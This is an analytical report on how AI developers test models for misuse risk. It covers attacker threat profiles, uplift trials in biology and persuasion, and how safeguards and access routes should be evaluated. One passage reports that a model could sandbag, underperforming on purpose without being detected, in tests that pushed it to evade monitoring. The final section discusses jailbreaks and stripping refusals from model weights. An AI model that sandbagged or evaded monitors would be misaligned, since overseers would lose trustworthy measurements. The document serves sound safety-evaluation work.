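OpenAI's novice and Anthropic's science graduate are similar because both have some training and neither is a specialist. Google DeepMind's phrase is harder to compare because it describes resources instead of skill. A virologist and a chemistry dropout with no money both have low resources, but a model would help them in very different ways. Meta avoids this problem by varying skill and resources separately, but "moderate skill" still needs a definition before anyone can recruit people who have it.

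Magic's entry for cyberattacks is the most useful to a tester. It specifies an education level, a time period and a budget, so an outsider could check whether a test matched it. Zhang argues more generally that many developers promise realistic tests, but that nobody can check whether a test is realistic until the developer has specified the attacker.

A developer may have a more detailed description than the short one it publishes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that organisations publish broad categories of attacker and consider sharing detailed profiles only with a limited group, because the details might help somebody plan an attack. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's brevity, but not of the three companies that describe nobody, because the words "novice with some technical training" reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

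Developers that release open-weight models (models anyone can download and alter) have the most reason to describe attackers, because they cannot take back a release. But Zhang found that major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such descriptions.

OpenAI's entry comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so its definition of a novice may change.

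### How the assumed attacker sets the threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it gives significant help with known types of weapon to individuals or groups with a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Zhang quotes both descriptions of the attacker from version 3.1 of the company's policy, dated 2 April 2026.

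The assumed attacker determines how much help a model must provide to reach a threshold. The science graduate in CB-1 lacks most of what a specialist knows, so clear explanations and patient help with failed experiments could count as significant help. The team in CB-2 already has that knowledge, so a model has to offer something the team's own experts could not easily provide. A model could therefore cross the CB-1 threshold while staying well below the one for CB-2.

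Whether a model gives an attacker "significant help" can depend on how help is measured. In an invented example, a weapon requires three difficult steps, and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each one without the model and a 50% chance with it. The novice's chance of completing all three rises from 0.1% to 12.5%, which is 125 times higher and a gain of about 12 percentage points. An expert's chance per step rises from 80% to 90%, so the overall chance rises from about 51% to 73%. That is only 1.4 times higher, but it is a gain of 22 percentage points. A developer will therefore worry more about novices if it looks at ratios, and more about experts if it looks at percentage points. The number of novices and experts also matters.

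Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show how hard the higher threshold is to assess. According to Zhang's summary, the experts who tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 judged that it multiplied a researcher's efforts but could not produce truly new insights. Anthropic still could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out that a model has reached the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

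That card predates version 3.1 of the policy, which assumes a different attacker, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Such a team need not belong to a state, so the newer wording covers more people. Evidence about what state programmes would gain doesn't show what a smaller private team would gain.

Experts who tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, likewise found it useful mainly for the speed and breadth of research. Whether speed counts as significant help depends on what the attacker is short of. A state programme may be no more dangerous if it finishes in six months instead of twelve. But a private team paying salaries out of savings might run out of money in the seventh month, so the time saved could determine whether it builds a weapon at all. A test that assumes a "moderately resourced" attacker therefore needs to give a figure for those resources.

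A threshold can also leave out the attacker's skill. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that a model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This description doesn't specify how skilled the attacker is. If the model does the skilled work, a threat profile has to focus on who can get access, who can pay for the computing and who would want to attack.

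### Six attributes instead of a label

Zhang proposes replacing labels such as "low-skilled" with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The attributes include technical sophistication (skill in using and altering AI models), domain knowledge (what the attacker already knows about biology, chemistry or hacking), infrastructure (what the attacker has access to now) and financial capacity (what the attacker could still buy).

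The table shows the ends of each scale and the two profiles he fills in. One profile is a microbiology researcher with extremist views who works alone in a shared university laboratory. The other is a small group of criminals who hack for money.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Redefines what is possible with AI | 2 of 5: runs own copy of a model | 3 of 5: builds software around models |
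| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5: some specific expertise | 2 of 5: knows the concepts, can follow instructions |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more people | 1 of 5: alone | 2 of 5: five people, informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can obtain | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4: restricted access through the university | 3 of 4: own purpose-built equipment |
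| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | More than six months | 4 of 5: one to six months | 2 of 5: one day to a week |

The researcher and the criminals could both be described as "moderately capable actors", but they need different tests. The researcher knows the biology but struggles with planning and logistics, so a virology quiz would reveal little about how much the model helps. Zhang suggests long planning tasks, with doctoral or postdoctoral scientists in the researcher's role. The criminals know less about their target, so the test for them should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target and lowers the expertise an attack requires. This test should run over several sessions spread across a few days.

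Other attributes of the assumed attacker also affect how the test should be run. If the attacker already knows how to do the early steps, the tester can supply them so that a failure at step two doesn't hide the help the model would have given at step six. If the attacker is a large organisation, several people should divide the work, since one person in one sitting cannot represent it. If the attacker has months, participants need time to get used to the tools before the tester judges what they can do.

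Zhang based the tiers on records of past attacks, which are thin in places, and on existing theories of expertise and terrorist organisation. The money tiers rest mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For comparison, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on its programme.

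The time tiers combine two measures that are hard to compare. For physical attacks, he used planning times from a database of American terrorism cases, though only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable information. For cyberattacks, he used the time intruders spent inside a network before detection, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. This leaves out preparation before the break-in, as he acknowledges, and a criminal group may spend months preparing an intrusion that lasts a week.

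### RAND's five tiers of attacker

RAND ranked attackers for a different purpose. Its 2024 report on securing AI models asked who might steal a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters. As Zhang summarises them, the five tiers are:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who take an easy opportunity;
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions;
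5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Each tier specifies staff, knowledge, equipment, money and time. The second tier, for example, is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

Grouping attackers by their combined resources works well for model theft, because attackers with more money usually also have more people and better equipment. It works badly for attackers who are strong in one area and weak in others. A lone microbiologist would rank among RAND's amateurs, because knowing biology doesn't help anyone break into a data centre, but this person might gain a great deal from talking to the model.

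Google DeepMind relies on this difference in its policy. It considers that the actors who would gain the most help with weapons are unlikely to steal a model at the level of RAND's third tier. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasons similarly. It advises that developers may not need the strongest protection for their weights unless they have identified a threat from sophisticated, well-resourced attackers.

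This reasoning is weak because the thief and the user can be different people. If a criminal syndicate steals the weights and posts them online, the microbiologist can download them without any hacking skills. A developer therefore needs one profile for the people who could release the model and another for those who could use it afterwards, and should ask whether the first group might supply the second.

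### People who mean no harm

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft excludes accidental harms from its scope, but its appendix on chemistry and biology suggests that organisations also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. The appendix is right to include careless users, because a dangerous virus can spread as far after an accident as after an attack.

A test for carelessness might assume a technician who asks a model how to run a reaction at twenty times the normal volume and never mentions ventilation. The technician won't try to trick the model or rephrase the request until it complies. The tester should therefore ask in ordinary words, use the finished product rather than a helpful-only model, and score whether the model points out the danger without being asked.

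Vulnerable users, such as children or people in acute distress, are those whom an answer could harm more than it would harm most people. They are usually in danger themselves rather than a danger to others, so their safety is mostly a matter for other kinds of test. But a user's intentions can change during a conversation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts motivation among the barriers to an attack. A person may never have thought of using a weapon, or may assume it is too difficult, and a model's answers could make the process look manageable. An isolated, angry teenager with no plan doesn't fit any attacker profile at the start of the conversation but might fit one by the end. Tests that give participants a harmful goal from the start cannot detect this change.

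The people who matter most in manipulation may never use the model themselves, because a propagandist can use it to produce material that the targets read. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework accordingly defined its Critical level for persuasion by the model's effect on targets. To reach that level, a model had to be able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

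A model that could do this only to the most suggestible 5% of people would not meet the "almost anyone" standard, even though that is 5 million people in an audience of 100 million. A test based on the average target would miss them too, so the tester has to report results for the most susceptible people separately.

OpenAI left persuasion out of its 2025 framework because, it said, the risk doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with part of the problem, but argues that OpenAI is still responsible too. That seems right for testing, because society can hardly prepare for a capability that the developer has stopped measuring, and the developer is best placed to measure it before release.

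### Are standard profiles worth having?

Zhang wants every developer to describe the attackers it assumes using the same six attributes, both in its policy and in each model's system card. An outside body would audit the descriptions and record them in a public register.

The main benefit is that results from different developers become comparable. Zhang points to companies' environmental and social ratings, where six agencies measured different attributes and their scores correlated at between 0.38 and 0.71. Developers could still disagree about which attackers matter, as long as they expressed their disagreement in the same terms.

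Writing the profile before the test also prevents a developer from changing it to suit the results. Otherwise, a developer whose model proved alarmingly helpful to biology graduates could decide afterwards that it had only ever been worried about people with no training.

One objection is that six numbered tiers look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Zhang's own examples support this. He describes the lone researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer products, which matches tier 1 for technical sophistication, but he assigns tier 2, for people who run their own models. The choice matters because only a researcher in tier 2 could download an open-weight model and use it without outside monitoring. He also puts the criminal group in a tier for equipment that attackers own and control, although the group rents its infrastructure. If Zhang can misplace his own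 examples, two companies will often place the same attacker differently.

The scheme also allows 12,500 profiles, far more than anyone could test, because five attributes have five tiers each and a sixth has four. Developers will test a handful, and a register full of precise codes may give the impression that they tested the rest.

The other objection is that profiles based on past cases describe typical attackers, while the worst harm may come from an exception. Forty plots are too few to reveal one. Even if none had cost more than $10 million, the true share of plots above that amount could still be as high as about 7%. Past attackers also worked without these models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model could reduce an attacker's need for collaborators. If so, people who would once have given up alone may become serious threats.

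This is a stronger argument against labels than against attributes. The label "terrorist" brings to mind a familiar figure, whereas a list of six attributes makes it easy to consider a person with deep knowledge, no money and plenty of time. The argument is also a reason for developers to test profiles beyond any approved set.

The false precision is easier to fix. Zhang allows ranges, so a developer that doesn't know whether an attacker would take a day or three weeks can write "up to one month". It can also change one attribute at a time and check whether its conclusion holds. For example, it could assume that the lone researcher has a friend who can retrain models. If the model still seems safe, the exact tier hardly matters. Otherwise, the decision to release depends on the researcher having no such friend, and the developer should say so in the system card.

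## How much do the people chosen for a test change its result?

To measure how much a model would help the attacker described in a threat profile, a developer has to recruit people to use the model, and those people will resemble the attacker only in some ways. Their knowledge, experience with AI, motivation and available time all affect the measured uplift.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group that has only ordinary resources such as web search. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Ideally, assessors score the work without knowing which group produced it. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the model probably caused the difference.

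Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it.

If 30% of people succeed with the model and 10% succeed without it, the ratio of the success rates is 3. If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite. One proposal is to treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible, but this sign is unreliable in a small trial. Suppose 1% of novices can do the task unaided. A control group of 76 people has a 47% chance of containing no successes, and in that case a single success in the group using the model would make the ratio infinite by chance.

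They also want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement. Some trials find no improvement, and a model that gives confident wrong answers could make people perform worse.

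The choice of participants affects both scores in the ratio, the one with the model and the one without it. Expertise raises the score without the model, which leaves less to gain, but it also helps a person notice when the model is wrong. Practice with AI mainly helps the group that has the model. Motivation and time help both groups, since even without the model a determined person can learn a lot from a search engine in two months. A team may already include someone who knows what the model would have explained.

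### Two trials of novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS reported, and describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor or written procedures, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

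Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

So few people finished that the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering success somewhat or more than doubling it. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would overstate the effect, because the same statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold increase for completing all three core tasks.

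AI looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain. The team, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices computer-based questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity. The paper reports that participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

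That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The laboratory trial's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, so it is fairer to compare it with 3.5.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biology-related fields | 10 people without a science or engineering background, and 47 with one who could program |
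| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding on a computer |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Practice with AI | Four hours of training for everyone | Some had evaluated models or written prompts before |
| Success | A physical sample that passed a measurement | A correct answer or working solution |

### What could explain the gap between them?

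The models are an unlikely explanation, because both trials offered leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The type of work is a more likely explanation. On a written test, a participant who gets a correct answer from a model can type it in and score the point. In a laboratory, they also have to carry out the steps by hand, avoid contaminating the samples and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

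Manual skill cannot be the whole explanation, however. In one laboratory task, participants had to work out which materials to request, and the models often recommended the wrong ones, errors that a trained biologist might have caught. People with AI made their first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate.

The resources given to the control group also matter. On one long task in the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper. The group without AI scored 0.582 and the group with AI scored 0.534, which was not a meaningful difference. They suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the result is weak evidence. Still, a trial that assumes an attacker starting from nothing will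 probably find more uplift than one that assumes an attacker who already has the right document.

The trials differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the results. A better test would give the same people the same models and have them write a procedure, then carry it out. If the models improved the writing but not the lab work, the type of work would explain the difference.

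Neither trial measures how much models available in late 2026 help people. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are changing.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

Most recent trials recruit novices on purpose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 people write attack plans with or without an unreleased model. For the chemical, biological and radiological plans, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in a related subject but not finished a degree in it.

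They excluded people below the minimum because they assumed that somebody without any technical education could not act on the model's guidance. That depends on the model as well as the person. If models become good enough at teaching, or begin to carry out steps themselves, the minimum will be too high, and a trial that keeps it will leave out people who have become capable with the model's help.

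The case for excluding experts is mixed. Gupta and colleagues worry that experts' existing knowledge would inflate the measured effect, but a randomised trial should prevent this because experts in the control group have the same knowledge. Their stronger reason is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before. But Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns teams with expert backing, and a trial of students who have taken one chemistry course provides almost no evidence about those teams.

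The same paper lists the earlier trials that included experts. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts that year and found no significant uplift. Both trials used older models than those that helped novices in 2025, and that alone could explain the difference between "no significant uplift" for experts and "three and a half times" for novices.

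A rough comparison is possible from the computer-based study, which reports scores for experts who had the internet but no AI. On its test about human pathogens, the average scores were:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 0.104 |
| Experts without AI | 0.310 |
| Models alone, on average | 0.411 |
| Novices with AI | 0.413 |

Novices gained 0.309 from AI. To gain as much, experts would have to score 0.619, far above the average score of either experts or models alone. An expert who copied the model's answers would gain only about 0.1. Novices therefore probably have more points to gain on this test, unless experts working with models score much higher than either does alone. That could happen if experts can tell which of the model's answers are wrong, but the study did not test this.

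Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, whereas a real expert attacker would have more time and an AI model. The result therefore shows that AI can bring novices to an expert's score on certain written tests, but not that novices with AI are more dangerous than experts with AI.

### Practice with AI, motivation and teamwork

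Two people with the same biology training can get very different results from the same model. In one study, novices with AI scored 0.253 on a test of molecular biology, about half the 0.492 that the models available to them scored on their own. The pattern reversed on one of the study's eight benchmarks, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. People in the study who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

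A developer that tests only with inexperienced users will tend to underestimate what a practised attacker could do. Testing with its own staff risks overestimating what many attackers could do, because AI company employees may have more technical skill than they do, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift trials. One, from an AI company, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. The practitioners' remedies include measuring participants' skill with AI at recruitment, training everyone beforehand, and assigning people at random within each level of experience so that one group doesn't get all the skilled users. The Amazon trial similarly balanced its groups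 on prior experience with AI.

Training participants well is difficult. Everyone in the laboratory trial received four hours of training before starting work, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. More time with a model evidently doesn't guarantee more skill, so a trial should measure both how much people use AI and how well they use it.

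Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a page about a fictional attacker's life and radicalisation, and asked them to plan as that person for six hours. Participants in the laboratory trial received hourly pay and a completion bonus. In the computer-based study, most of the people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good results. Someone driven by hatred might keep going after repeated failures, when a paid volunteer would want to stop.

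It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the measured uplift. Determined people without AI might eventually find what they need by searching, which would shrink the model's advantage. But determined people with AI might keep questioning the model until it gives them something that works, which would increase it. None of these three trials varied motivation, so they don't show which effect is larger.

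The deadline has a similar effect. In the laboratory trial, people with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner than those without it. A shorter trial might have found a larger gap in success, and a longer one might have given the control group time to catch up.

Participants in the laboratory trial also worked alone, and the researchers blocked email and chat. These conditions fit a lone attacker but not a gang or a state programme. The research institute RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. Gupta and colleagues note that the models in that exercise dated from the summer of 2023, so the result gives little guidance about teams today. A team could gain less from a model because its members already fill one another's gaps, or more because several people can check the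 model's answers and divide the work.

### When the people tested are the targets

A persuasion trial measures how much other people change their minds, so its result depends on who the targets are and which human persuaders serve as the comparison.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 targets. In the first three, a target rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinion more than any group of humans did, but the size of its lead depended on who the humans were:

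| Human persuaders | The AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

A developer that compared its model only with ordinary online workers would report nearly twice the advantage of one that hired debaters for the comparison. Both figures would be accurate, but which one matters depends on whom a propagandist could hire instead of using the AI.

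The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their own past conversations. This coaching added about 1 percentage point to their effect, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Restricting the AI made more difference than coaching the humans. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that its speed and the volume of information it supplies account for much of its advantage.

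The choice of targets made a comparable difference. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable, though the favourable group had less room to move. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. The AI had a significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined.

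In the fourth experiment, targets could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI therefore had more than three times the canvassers' effect on real donations, though the sums were small.

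Time also affects the results for targets. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A test that ends with the conversation would greatly overstate lasting influence, but it might suit a campaign in the last week before an election.

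The targets in these experiments were online volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and the policy questions were British. Google DeepMind tested a wider range of people and subjects in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants either discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read biased information cards. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques in some conversations, and in others gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

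The effects differed significantly between countries and between topics, so a developer cannot assume that a model that barely changes British voters' minds will be equally harmless when it gives financial advice in India. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Counting these techniques in transcripts therefore cannot replace testing the model on recruited participants, although it is cheaper.

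In these studies, the researchers wrote the AI's instructions and decided whom it would talk to, so the results don't show how well a propagandist would use it. A skilled campaigner might get more out of the model than a clumsy one by choosing easier targets and better arguments. To measure how much the AI helps a misuser, a trial would have to let different people direct it and then compare how much each of them persuaded the targets.

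### How far can volunteers stand in for attackers?

Trials of misuse have a problem with external validity, meaning their results may not hold for other people and settings. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that the students or professionals who stand in for attackers have different motives and constraints from real attackers. Cost can also keep researchers from recruiting the people they want to study, even when those people are law-abiding. One researcher recruited law students instead of lawyers because lawyers' time was too expensive.

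The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which dealt at least partly with misuse. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach.

How large a sample needs to be depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. In the laboratory trial, the control group's success rate was 6.6%. By the standard formula, detecting a fivefold rise from that rate would take about 50 people in each group, so the trial was large enough for that purpose. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, it would have needed about 250 in each group, more than three times as many as it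 had.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters also guessed too high. Future trials could run a larger pilot first or choose tasks that more novices can finish.

When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. The laboratory trial's interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, so it would support a claim that AI's effect was less than fivefold, but not that it was less than twofold.

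Strict statistical rules can also make a test miss a risk. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they revised an existing plan with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon then changed the model and retested it. Vaccaro and colleagues would also report the uncorrected results, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That seems the better practice, at least for deciding what to test again.

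In the revision half of the Amazon trial, people had a second session of four hours to revise their plans with the model, but no group got a second session without it. Any improvement could therefore come partly from the extra time.

Even in a well-designed trial, an average can hide a large effect on a few participants. Suppose two groups of 100 novices each include five unusually patient and resourceful people, the ones most like a capable attacker. The model raises these people's chance of success from 20% to 80% and does nothing for the other 95, who always fail. On average, one person would succeed in the group without the model and four in the group with it, and the trial would probably find no significant uplift.

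It helps to enlarge the sample, recruit more people of the relevant kind and watch them closely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that several interviewees found it useful to record participants' education, experience with AI and ways of thinking. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) supports observing participants even when a study is small. Its pilot, which had ten people by Gupta and colleagues' count, was too small for statistical conclusions, including how often a model helps. But by watching inexperienced people work with ChatGPT in a laboratory, the researchers could see how it helped, and they identified several points at which controls might hinder misuse without blocking legitimate work.

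### Trials finish after the models have moved on

A human trial takes months to plan, run and analyse. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last few weeks, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

A model can also change without notice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If half the participants use a model before such an update and half use it afterward, the two groups receive different treatments. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available throughout a study.

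Participants' skill with AI also changes over time. Another practitioner distinguished how well people use AI now from how well they would use a newly released model after several years of practice. A trial measures current skill, but a release decision often depends on the skill people would have after that practice. This matters especially for a model that anyone can download, because its users can go on learning for as long as they keep it.

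Vaccaro and colleagues propose using statistical forecasts of uplift between human trials. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift rises with a model's benchmark scores, then apply that relationship to a new model. They would run new human trials as spot checks and whenever the forecast crossed a preset limit.

The forecast would need far more trials than now exist. A formula with six benchmarks has six weights to estimate, so it could fit six or fewer trials perfectly and still predict nothing. The trials would also have to resemble one another. The models that helped novices so much on a computer had little measurable effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work, so a formula based on written tests could badly overestimate uplift in the laboratory. It could also underestimate that uplift if a later model became much better at guiding people through practical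 work without a matching rise in its written scores.

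## What model access, safeguards and tools should a test assume?

An attacker's success also depends on which version of a model they can reach. The same person might be refused in a public app, get a full answer through a security company's account, and face no refusals from a downloaded copy that someone else has retrained. A developer therefore has to choose a model version, tools and safeguards for each way people could get access.

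### Separate tests for ability and safeguards

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 30% of attempts without safeguards, and a user gets past its safeguards in 2% of attempts. If the two chances are independent, 0.6% of attempts with the finished product succeed. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 55% chance of seeing no successes, the same result as with a model that cannot do the task. The difference between the two models matters once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works every time, because the capable model's success rate then rises from 0.6% to 30%, while the incapable model's stays at zero.

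A developer therefore needs two tests. The capability test uses a helpful-only model with the filters off and measures what the model can do. The safeguard test uses the version people will get and measures how hard it is to obtain dangerous help from it. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, Practice 4.1 covers capability and Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, in which a team tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would.

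Switching off the filters is not enough for the capability test, because refusal training changes the model itself. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives cybersecurity defenders less restricted models. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and in August 2026 OpenAI set up two tiers for them. Daybreak Blue gives customers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that the model still refuses some requests that could serve either attack or defence. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

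OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. A tester who removed the filters and took the 2% as a measure of ability would have been badly misled. Refusals may not explain the whole gap, since OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to perform better on certain tasks.

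A low score could also come from deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model, could sandbag without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it does not establish whether the model would hide an ability without instructions.

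Testers can examine safeguards one layer at a time. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in the released product, so the results measure only the refusal training. The company can use them to see whether that layer needs work, but not to estimate how often real users would get past all the safeguards. If refusals stop 99% of harmful requests and a classifier independently stops 99% of the rest, one request in 10,000 succeeds. But a disguised request may get past both layers for the same reason, in which case as many as one in 100 could succeed. The developer has to attack the complete product to find out which figure is closer.

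The safeguards a tester faces also depend on the account. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, and it applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18. Testers should assume an account with a clean record, because a red team on a flagged account would face tougher safeguards than a careful attacker who hasn't been flagged.

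### Seven access routes

The table applies this separation to each route. The second and third columns describe the capability test, and the last describes the safeguard test.

| Access route | Model version | Tools | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Helpful-only version | Everything in the app, plus what a user can do by hand | The finished app, from an ordinary account |
| API | Helpful-only version | Strong scaffolding, a code interpreter, internet access, automated attempts | The API as customers get it, with monitoring on |
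| Vetted access | The version that approved customers get, with any remaining refusals removed | The professional tools of the field | Account checks and monitoring, against a stolen account and a dishonest employee |
| Fine-tuning service | Helpful-only version after further training on relevant data | As for the API | Whether the service accepts harmful training data, and whether the retrained model still refuses |
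| Downloadable weights | A version fine-tuned for the dangerous task, without refusals | Anything an attacker could connect, with an allowance for later tools | How much effort it takes to remove the refusals |
| Use inside the company | The most capable internal version, released or not | Copies of the company's internal tools, in isolation | Monitoring and access limits, against a malicious employee and the model itself |
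| Stolen weights | The most dangerous version in storage, after fine-tuning | As for downloadable weights | Security against theft |

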